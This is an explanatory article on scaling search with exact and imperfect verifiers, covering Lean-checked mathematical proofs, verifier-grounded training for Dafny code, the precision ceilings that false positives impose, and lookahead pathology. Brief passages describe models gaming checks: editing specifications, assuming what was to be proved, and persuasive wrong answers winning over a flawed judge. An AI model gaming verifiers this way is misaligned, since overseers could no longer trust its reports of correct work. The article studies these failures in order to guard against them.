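Some search agents use a numerical evaluator, a program that gives each candidate a score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way. One of its problems was the packing puzzle that Wei mentions, with eleven hexagons of side one inside the smallest possible regular hexagon. The search goes roughly like this:

1. A person writes a simple starting program that outputs a position and angle for each of the eleven hexagons. The person also writes the evaluator, which checks that no two hexagons overlap and measures the outer hexagon they need.
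2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its store and shows it to a Gemini model, along with its score and some other good programs. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the arrangement it produces.
4. Programs that score well go into the store, along with some that are merely different, and the loop starts again from one of them.

AlphaEvolve reduced the side length of the outer hexagon from the previous record of 3.943 to 3.931. Its evaluator let it tell which of two unfinished attempts was closer to the goal, which a plain accept-or-reject check can't do.

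A computer normally does this geometry with rounded numbers, so it might miss a tiny overlap, but that hardly matters here. If two hexagons overlap by a billionth, moving all the centres apart by one part in a billion removes the overlap and enlarges the outer hexagon by about four billionths, far less than the 0.012 improvement on the record. Rounding would matter more in a problem where candidates differ by very little, or where the agent can gain a lot by slightly violating a constraint.

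Scoring more arrangements cannot establish that 3.931 is the smallest possible side. That would take a proof covering every possible arrangement, and Lean can check proofs of this kind.

### What Lean checked in 2026, and what people did

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and says that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of them within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes that proof as machine-verified, but adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. How much people contribute varies by case.

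The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and Lean checked the proof.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), which would take a person some 700 years to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

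OpenAI's staff made several of the strategic decisions. They asked some groups of agents to prove that a breakdown can happen and others to prove that it can't. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other famous problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

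OpenAI had started after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. According to Scientific American, the two had used language models and an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to prove a breakdown for the Euler equations in August. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

The agents first produced an ordinary written proof, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The result is strong evidence that search can scale to very hard problems and that an exact verifier can confirm what the search finds. It is weaker evidence that the verifier guided the search, because OpenAI's account mentions Lean only for translating and checking the finished proof. Quanta Magazine reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check gave mathematicians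 confidence in the proof, whereas refereeing a proof this difficult by hand could take months.

**Matrix multiplication.** The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, and by 2024 faster methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's models proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4, or 2.25, not 2 as many researchers had expected. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, a manuscript in October showed that a method with this exponent exists, and one in November showed that no method has a lower one.

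Rafael Pass has since proved the first half independently. Other mathematicians have extended the result to more number systems, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

The Lean proof covers the exponent, but not everything in the November manuscript. Its model of computation allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the manuscript also allows division and gives a minimum number of operations for each matrix size. Maier considers the difference small for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt the Lean proof on 5 December and that it passed two separately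 written checkers.

**Cohen–Lenstra.** Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures this failure. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different kinds of class group occur. Some elements of a class group give the identity when five copies of the element are combined. Each group has 1, 5, 25 or some higher power of 5 of these elements, and Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the average over number systems like the one above is exactly 2.

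Google DeepMind proved this case in December. Computing examples could only have suggested the answer, because the average is over infinitely many number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of agents called Cogentic found the proof, guided by one mathematician, Carlo Pagano, who also used a second AI system. Lean checked the main theorems of the paper and a companion paper, using only Lean's standard assumptions.

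These successes came out of many attempts. OpenAI gave its models about 4,000 research questions, and by late November its collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs are safer, because if the three share one mistake, there was a better than even chance that it would occur in manuscripts without Lean proofs anyway. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the manuscripts that have Lean proofs.

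### Training a model against a program verifier

An exact verifier can also help train a generator. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, tried this with Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier. One of their examples is a function that looks for a value x in a list and returns its position, i. The specification has three conditions:

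- i lies between 0 and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x.
- No item before position i is x.

Together they mean the function returns the first position where x occurs, or the length of the list if x isn't there. The verifier breaks the specification into logical statements called proof obligations and tries to prove each one for every possible list. It usually needs hints. For a loop, the programmer has to supply a fact that stays true on every pass, such as "no item before position i is x".

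Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score better than the others. A pass-or-fail score gives it nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. The researchers therefore gave partial credit:

s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V

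Here Ω is the weighted share of obligations that the program satisfies, from 0 to 1. A is 1 if the model changed the specification, P is 1 if it assumed something it was supposed to prove, and V is 1 if the whole program passes honestly. Each is otherwise 0. An honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one scores at least 2. Changing the specification leaves the score at 0 or below, and assuming something that was supposed to be proved brings it to −2 or below. The researchers fixed the list of obligations before each attempt so a model couldn't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

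A second model, trained only to write the hints, filled in missing parts of the first model's proofs, and the training used whichever version scored higher. The table gives the share of unseen DafnyBench tasks that a 35-billion-parameter model solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Writing only the hints | Writing the program and the hints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
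| Imitating finished proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial-credit reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Ma and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on these same unseen tasks, so the training results are somewhat inflated. This applies to all three kinds of training and is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 22 points between the two rewards, which both came from the same exact verifier. An exact verdict is enough to choose which program to submit, but training on hard tasks also benefits from knowing how close a failed program came, much as Wei's verifier's law would suggest.

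Some of what the model learned carried over to Rust, although its training included neither the language nor its verifier. The share of Rust problems the model solved rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Suppose someone leaves out the third condition in the search example. A function that always returns the list's length then satisfies the specification, even though it never finds anything. The verifier will correctly certify this function for every possible list.

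The same problem arose with a much harder theorem. OpenAI's models produced a Lean proof that a four-dimensional quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, the physicists' framework for the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the result and explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

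The committee at first found the formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The checking took expert time. In a statement on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and they reported the outcome later that month. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, which no proof checker would have detected.

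Still, reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, while its Lean proof is 13 million lines long. Maier found that the file stating the matrix result was short and readable. A tool called Comparator can then confirm that a proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so a person doesn't have to search the proof for hidden assumptions. Both steps require access to the formal statement. As of 5 December, DeepMind had not yet released its Lean files for Cohen–Lenstra, according to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

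Statements about ordinary software are longer and less standard. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench but 117 in SWE-Proof, which Ma and colleagues built from real changes to Python projects. Their agent had to write both a patch and a small formal model of what the patch should do. The verifier checked only the model, while the project's tests checked the patch. Before training on this combined task, the agent's formal models passed in 76.1% of cases and its patches in 59.6%. So in at least 16.5% of cases, the agent proved its model correct but failed to fix the software.

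### Is verification why mathematics moved so fast?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own test of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

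The papers' rejection is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing, because showing a trend takes repeated measurements. Rejection is also a pass-or-fail score, so a paper that narrowly misses the standard counts the same as one that makes no sense. Agents could therefore improve a great deal before the result changed.

Mathematics and code may also have progressed quickly for other reasons. Both fields have huge amounts of public text, and an agent can do nearly all the work on a computer. They have also attracted a lot of money and attention, as OpenAI's spending on a single problem shows. But these causes are hard to separate from verification. Easy checking produces data, because a developer with a proof checker can generate new training examples and discard the wrong ones. It probably attracts investment too, because a company can show that it has succeeded.

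Informal proofs are more direct evidence against the idea that exact checks explain the progress. Aarhus University distinguishes AI systems that write proofs for a computer to check from those that write ordinary arguments for experts to check, and the second kind has done very well. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's collection had no Lean proof, and its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before anyone translated it into Lean. One possible explanation is that models learn to reason carefully on problems with exact checks and then apply that skill to problems without them. The improvement on Rust problems is a modest example of such transfer, although those problems also had an exact verifier.

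AI has also made progress where checks are slow and noisy. In forecasting, a question such as whether a parliament will pass a law by June has a clear answer, but the answer may take months to arrive, and one correct forecast could be luck. Reliably telling a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time takes roughly 800 yes-or-no questions. Developers can avoid the delay by using questions whose answers are already known, provided the model hasn't read about the outcome. Halawi and colleagues did this in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They trained a model on the forecasts it had made that beat the human crowd's, and the system came close to the crowd's accuracy.

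A large supply of past outcomes can therefore make up for a slow or noisy check. It is less clear what could make up for one when the output is a research paper, where reviewers may disagree about what a good result would be.

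## How do errors in checking limit what more search can buy?

Few verifiers are free of errors, so an agent that keeps drawing candidates will eventually draw a wrong one that its verifier accepts. How much harm this does depends on the chance that a single candidate is correct and on the verifier's true and false positive rates.

### The success formula

Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of the correct candidates and a share f of the wrong ones. A draw can then end in three ways:

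- The candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = tp.
- The candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability f(1 − p).
- The verifier rejects the candidate, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p).

In rejection sampling, the agent submits the first candidate the verifier accepts. It succeeds on draw k if the verifier rejects k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding up these probabilities for the first N draws gives

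success after N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The factor on the right is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the precision ceiling, and it doesn't depend on N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for an agent that draws all N candidates and submits one of the accepted candidates at random.

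Suppose a generator solves a hard task once in 100 draws, and a verifier is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong candidates (t = 0.9 and f = 0.1). In 1,000 draws, about 10 candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 99 of the roughly 990 wrong ones. Only 9 of the 108 accepted candidates are correct, so the ceiling is 8.3%. If f were 0.001, the verifier would accept about one wrong candidate instead of 99, and the ceiling would be 90%.

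| Draws | Coverage | Success with f = 0.1 | Success with f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.3% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 8.3% | 57.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 8.3% | 89.5% |

With the worse verifier, the agent's success has nearly reached its ceiling after 50 draws, when coverage is still below 40%. Later draws increase coverage but barely improve success.

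False positives do little harm while N is small. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that has the same true positive rate but never accepts a wrong candidate. For f = 0.001, the loss after ten draws is at most one percentage point, so a developer who tried only ten would hardly notice the verifier's mistakes.

### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

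The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are

(t/f) × p/(1 − p),

so the verifier multiplies the generator's own odds by t/f. The table shows the highest false positive rate that still allows a given ceiling, for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates.

| Solve rate | For a 50% ceiling | For a 90% ceiling | For a 99% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
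| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0009% |

On hard tasks, then, the false positive rate f must be well below the solve rate. This is a problem because people most want to search longer on hard tasks. Rates this low are also difficult to measure. To be 95% sure that f is below 0.1%, a developer would have to run the verifier on about 3,000 wrong candidates without seeing it accept any.

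A better generator also raises the ceiling. In the example, halving f and doubling p have almost the same effect, and either would raise the ceiling from 8.3% to about 15%. Rejecting correct candidates lowers the ceiling, and halving t lowers it as much as doubling f. These rejections are harmless in the long run only if the verifier never passes a wrong candidate. Otherwise, each extra draw gives another wrong candidate a chance to pass.

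The formula assumes that the draws are independent, and it describes a single task, so putting averages across tasks into it can be badly misleading. Suppose a generator solves half its tasks 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 throughout. The ceilings are 90% and 8.3%, which average 49%, but entering the average solve rate of 25.5% gives a ceiling of 75%. Iyengar reports a similar problem with coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

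False positive rates differ between tasks as well. If they are close to zero on some tasks, overall success can keep creeping upwards for much longer than the example suggests. On a given task, f is also a property of the wrong candidates the generator tends to produce, so running the same tests on the same program again won't lower it. (Repeated opinions from judge models have a related problem.)

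### Where should the threshold be?

Many verifiers give a score, and the agent has to choose a threshold for accepting a candidate. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong candidates through, but fewer correct ones too. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting t, the share of correct candidates accepted, against f, the share of wrong candidates accepted, for every threshold. As the threshold rises, the curve runs from the top right corner, where the verifier accepts everything, to the bottom left, where it accepts almost nothing.

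A stricter threshold raises the ceiling only if it raises t/f. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that what matters in the end is the slope of the curve at its bottom left corner, the origin. If the slope there is m, success approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

as the agent becomes pickier and draws more candidates. With p = 0.01, a slope of 9 gives the familiar 8.3%, and a slope of 900 gives 90%. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin, and success approaches 100%.

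Two hypothetical judges show how much this corner matters. The generator is right 20% of the time, and the agent uses best-of-N, breaking ties at random. A strict judge gives a high mark to half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A lenient judge gives a high mark to all of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Both judges give every other answer a low mark.

| Candidates drawn | Success with the strict judge | Success with the lenient judge |
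|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 35% | 31% |
| 10 | 69% | 33% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 33% |

These judges score the same on standard measures of quality. Both have an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, meaning that a correct answer beats a wrong one 75% of the time if a tie counts as half a win. Youden's index, t − f, is 0.5 for both. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses this index in its analysis of imperfect verifiers. Its result implies that rejection sampling improves on a single draw by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. The share of answers given high marks, s, is 10% for the strict judge and 60% for the lenient one, so the gain is six times larger with the strict judge.

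Proof checkers resemble the strict judge, since they accept no wrong proofs but reject many correct arguments that nobody has written in a formal language. Test suites are more like the lenient judge. They usually pass correct programs, but they also pass any wrong program whose error they don't expose. They are therefore good for discarding bad candidates but a poor basis for a long search on a hard task.

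### Rejection sampling or best-of-N?

With the strict judge, an agent that keeps drawing until it gets a high mark needs ten draws on average and is always right, while best-of-N with ten draws is right 69% of the time. With the lenient judge, drawing until a high mark takes 1.7 draws on average and is right 33% of the time, while best-of-N with two draws is right 28% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N at the same average number of draws, provided the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always indicates a better chance of being correct. Best-of-N makes all N draws even if the first candidate scores high, and it must submit a low-scoring candidate if it finds nothing better. Rejection sampling stops once a candidate scores high enough, so it can use the draws saved on short runs for runs that need more. The advantage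 disappears as the number of draws grows, because both methods approach the same limit.

Best-of-N still has practical advantages over rejection sampling. The developer knows in advance how many candidates to draw and can generate them all at once. With the strict judge, about 4% of rejection-sampling runs need more than 30 draws. Rejection sampling also requires the developer to choose a threshold, which takes some knowledge of how the verifier scores candidates.

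The theory covers a single question whose answers are either right or wrong. To test it, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of a few school maths problems from GSM8K and had Qwen3 and Llama models score them. The formulas closely predicted the success of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. But the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same responses they used to simulate the search, so the result confirms the mathematics more than it shows that the formulas can forecast new results. On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, rejection sampling again did better at first, and best-of-N caught up as it drew more candidates.

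The limit may also apply to training. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward comes from a fixed accept-or-reject verifier, weakening this penalty makes the ideal trained model produce the same mix of answers as rejection sampling. A model trained this way could have the same precision ceiling as an agent that searches.

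### Can a small trial predict a large search?

The success rates for one or two draws can't be used to distinguish the strict judge from the lenient one, although one eventually leads to perfect answers and the other is stuck at a success rate of a third. Dorner and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, success that rises steadily up to some budget may eventually become perfect or may not improve any further. If the curve isn't concave, success could even fall to zero. Success at small budgets depends mostly on the top right of the curve, where the verifier is lenient, while success at large budgets depends on the part near the origin.

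On one GSM8K question, best-of-N gave almost identical results with different verifiers for up to three draws, after which the results diverged. Across the whole test set, a verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion at small budgets, but there was a noticeable gap between them at larger budgets.

These results rule out extrapolating from success rates alone. A developer who can label some candidates as correct or wrong can measure the verifier's errors directly. Iyengar does this with SPLIT, which fits the success formula to a small labelled sample and uses it to allocate a fixed budget. On unseen tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting. SPLIT was less successful at predicting the success rates of large searches. It clearly beat ordinary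 curve extrapolation in some cases where the verifier limited success, but did no better for systems that submit the top-scoring candidate. Choosing an allocation is easier than predicting its success rate, because an error that affects every allocation equally doesn't change their ranking.

### When the highest scores are misleading

The results so far mostly assume that a higher score means a better chance of being correct. If a few persuasive wrong answers get the highest scores, best-of-N can get worse with more draws. Suppose a judge scores candidates out of ten, as follows.

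| Mark | Share of candidates | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 9 | 29% | 80% |
| 8 or less | 70% | 20% |

For simplicity, this example treats all marks of 8 or less as ties. A single candidate is correct 37% of the time. With ten draws, best-of-N is correct 72% of the time, because the winner usually has a 9. With 100 draws, the winner more often has a 10, which is less likely to be correct than a 9, and success falls to 36%. With 500 draws, it falls to about 10%.

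Iyengar proves that, as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N always approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. Its accuracy therefore depends on a small group of candidates that a developer may rarely see in testing. In this example, about one candidate in a hundred would score 10. An agent that accepted the first candidate scoring 9 or 10 would do much better, with a maximum accuracy of 78%. Optimising a generator against such a judge makes persuasive wrong answers more common.

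### When wrong answers have a cost

For a single task, the probability of success given by the formula never falls as N grows, so more draws can't hurt if computing is free. But the formula treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. In practice, a program with a hidden security flaw may do far more damage than no program.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −L, and submitting nothing is worth 0. If p, t and f are known for the task, another draw is worthwhile whenever tp is greater than L × f(1 − p). Earlier rejections don't change this condition, so the agent should either keep drawing until the verifier accepts something or not start. If L is 4, it should start only if the precision ceiling is above 80%.

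The best number of draws becomes finite when the task's difficulty is unknown. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B and HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, so the next accepted program is less likely to be correct.

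| Draw | Chance that the task is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Highest cost at which the draw is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 0.62 |

If a wrong program does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should try once and give up if the tests reject the result. If it does ten times as much harm, the agent shouldn't try at all. In actual runs on HumanEval, with the harm set at four times the benefit, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they compared.

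Even in this model, the best number of attempts isn't always finite. The last column levels off at about 0.6, so if the harm from a wrong program is below that, the agent should keep trying until the tests accept a program. That might be reasonable for a draft that a person will read anyway.

### Checking the work step by step

Checking intermediate results can save an enormous amount of search when the checks are exact, as with a Lean proof that divides into 100 parts. If the checks are imperfect, each step has a precision ceiling, and the ceilings multiply across steps. If a generator gets each step right half the time, and the checker accepts 90% of correct steps (t = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1), the ceiling is 90% per step. The chance that every accepted step is correct is then 35% over ten independent steps and 0.003% over a hundred. An even chance over a hundred steps would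 require a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

Step-level verifiers often give a score instead of a verdict. The score estimates how promising an unfinished answer is, and the agent uses it to choose the next step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in these scores can add up.

One of their examples is a generator that writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where a string is correct if it contains no *c*. A perfect verifier would exclude *c* and leave *a* and *b* equally likely. If the verifier instead overrates every string that ends in *a* by 10%, an agent that follows it will write *a* about 52.4% of the time. A string of 10,000 letters will then contain about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, whereas chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 100. The strings are all still correct, but they are less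 varied, and the agent will hardly ever produce some kinds of correct answer.

In another example, the verifier's errors do affect quality. The generator writes zeros and ones at random, and ones are better. With accurate scores, the agent would write a one 73% of the time. But the verifier's score is one step late, so it doesn't reflect the newest digit until the agent has already chosen it, and the agent chooses between zero and one at random.

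Rohatgi and colleagues address this problem by letting the agent undo steps, so that information the verifier gives late becomes useful again. Their algorithm, VGB, randomly adds a step or deletes the last one. It favours additions that are likely under the generator and that the verifier scores highly, and it deletes more often when the possible next steps score poorly. In the example with the late verifier, each time the algorithm moves from a point in the middle of the string, it deletes the last digit 65% of the time if that digit is a zero and 41% of the time if it is a one.

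If the check on the finished answer is exact and the intermediate scores are wrong by at most a constant factor, the distribution of VGB's answers can be made as close as desired to the intended one, however long the answers are. Without an exact final check this is impossible, but the errors still don't build up with length in the same way. A simple version of VGB takes on the order of H³ moves to produce an answer of H steps, and a refinement reduces this to H². Both versions are slower than never backtracking, but far faster than drawing whole answers until one is correct, which can take exponentially long.

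The experiments used small models and simple tasks, such as completing strings of matched brackets and writing test cases for a short Python function. On the bracket task, no competing method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. VGB usually needed more computation than simpler methods, although it was faster on an artificial task where some steps were much harder to judge than others. An agent can also go back only if it can undo its steps, which is possible after adding a line of code but not after sending an email.

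### When looking further ahead leads to worse moves

When scores are imperfect, searching further can make choices worse. A game-playing program that uses minimax scores the positions where its search stops, then works backwards on the assumption that each player will choose the best available move. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that in an infinite class of games, looking further ahead brings the program's choice closer and closer to a random pick, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Almost everyone had believed that looking further ahead improved the choice of move.

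This happens because the moves increasingly end up with the same score. When each turn has many possible moves, some position usually gets a top score by mistake, and minimax picks it. After several levels of this, good and bad moves can look equally promising.

A game invented by Judea Pearl shows the effect. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly assigned to one of the two players. The players take turns dividing the board into strips and discarding all but one, and the owner of the last square wins. An obvious way to score a position is to count the squares that belong to each player. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) tested this score on a choice between a winning move and a losing one. It also tested a version of the game in which similar positions tend to have similar values. The table shows how often minimax chose the winning move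 in six-move games with six options at each turn.

| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game | Version with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 59.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 56.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, searching deeper makes the choices steadily worse until the search comes within one move of the end, where counting squares is enough to tell a won position from a lost one. Extra depth helps in this game only when the search reaches positions that can be checked accurately.

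Chess programs such as Deep Blue clearly benefit from looking further ahead. One reason may be that a single chess move usually changes a position only a little, as in Nau's second game. Pearl suggested another reason, which is that some lines of play end early. According to Nau, Pearl showed that for a certain class of games, such early endings make the effect vanish, but without them each extra level of search must cut the scoring error by more than half to avoid it. Chess has many early endings, which give the search some exact results to work with.

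Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later found, in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), that the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the scoring function can give only a few different scores. The effect isn't widespread in real games, but it occurs in some parts of chess.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, also found the effect in the newer search method made famous by the Go program AlphaGo. This method averages the results of many sampled lines of play instead of assuming the best move at every level. Their proof applies even with perfect scores, but only if the search puts an extreme weight on exploring neglected moves. For a search of 1,000 positions, the weight would have to be about 8,500, while textbook values are close to 1. Their experiments, which are more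 relevant, showed the effect under a wide range of conditions, but only in artificial games.

Most search agents have no opponent, so route-finding is a closer comparison than chess. *Thinking Too Much*, a study of programs that find paths across a map, describes a practical problem in which searching further ahead can lead to worse choices. Earlier studies of searches without an opponent differ on what prevents this. In one, estimates that never exaggerated the remaining distance prevented it, provided they were also consistent with each other. In another, on a sliding-tile puzzle, pessimistic estimates prevented it.

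## What happened when search was scaled with imperfect checks in mathematics and code?

Researchers began testing these limits on language models in 2024 by sampling hundreds or thousands of answers to the same problem. Most of those models are now far out of date, so the shapes of the curves matter more than the exact scores.

### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples) rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. They tried three ways to pick one answer without the answer key: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the share of problems answered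 correctly by the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

High coverage could in principle come from lucky guesses, which no verifier could tell apart from other guesses. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the expected answer on easier problems from GSM8K. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, it was valid in 11 of 15, and three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. At least on GSM8K, then, a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to recognise.

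The results for code looked better. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt. Given 250 attempts per bug, it fixed 56% at least once, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. However, the same tests both identified the successful attempts and graded them. A developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests, and any wrong program that passed them would have counted as a fix.

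Some of the tests were also faulty. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same program could pass the tests on one run and fail them on the next. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks, as the verifier. To avoid grading programs with the same tests that had selected them, they ran the accepted programs on much longer sets of tests and treated those results as the truth. They had 50 programs per MBPP task and, for most models, at least 200 per HumanEval task.

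A weak model with an unlimited budget can keep trying until a program passes. It can match a single attempt by a strong model only if

P(correct | passes the tests) for the weak model ≥ P(correct) for the strong model.

Several models failed this condition against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, so no amount of sampling would have let them match it. In general, weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Much of this came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed were wrong, and the link between a model's ability and its share of wrong programs was stronger on those tasks. The wrong programs that passed also tended to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length less closely.

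When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For the Code Llama and Command models, it was much higher when the penalty was small, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

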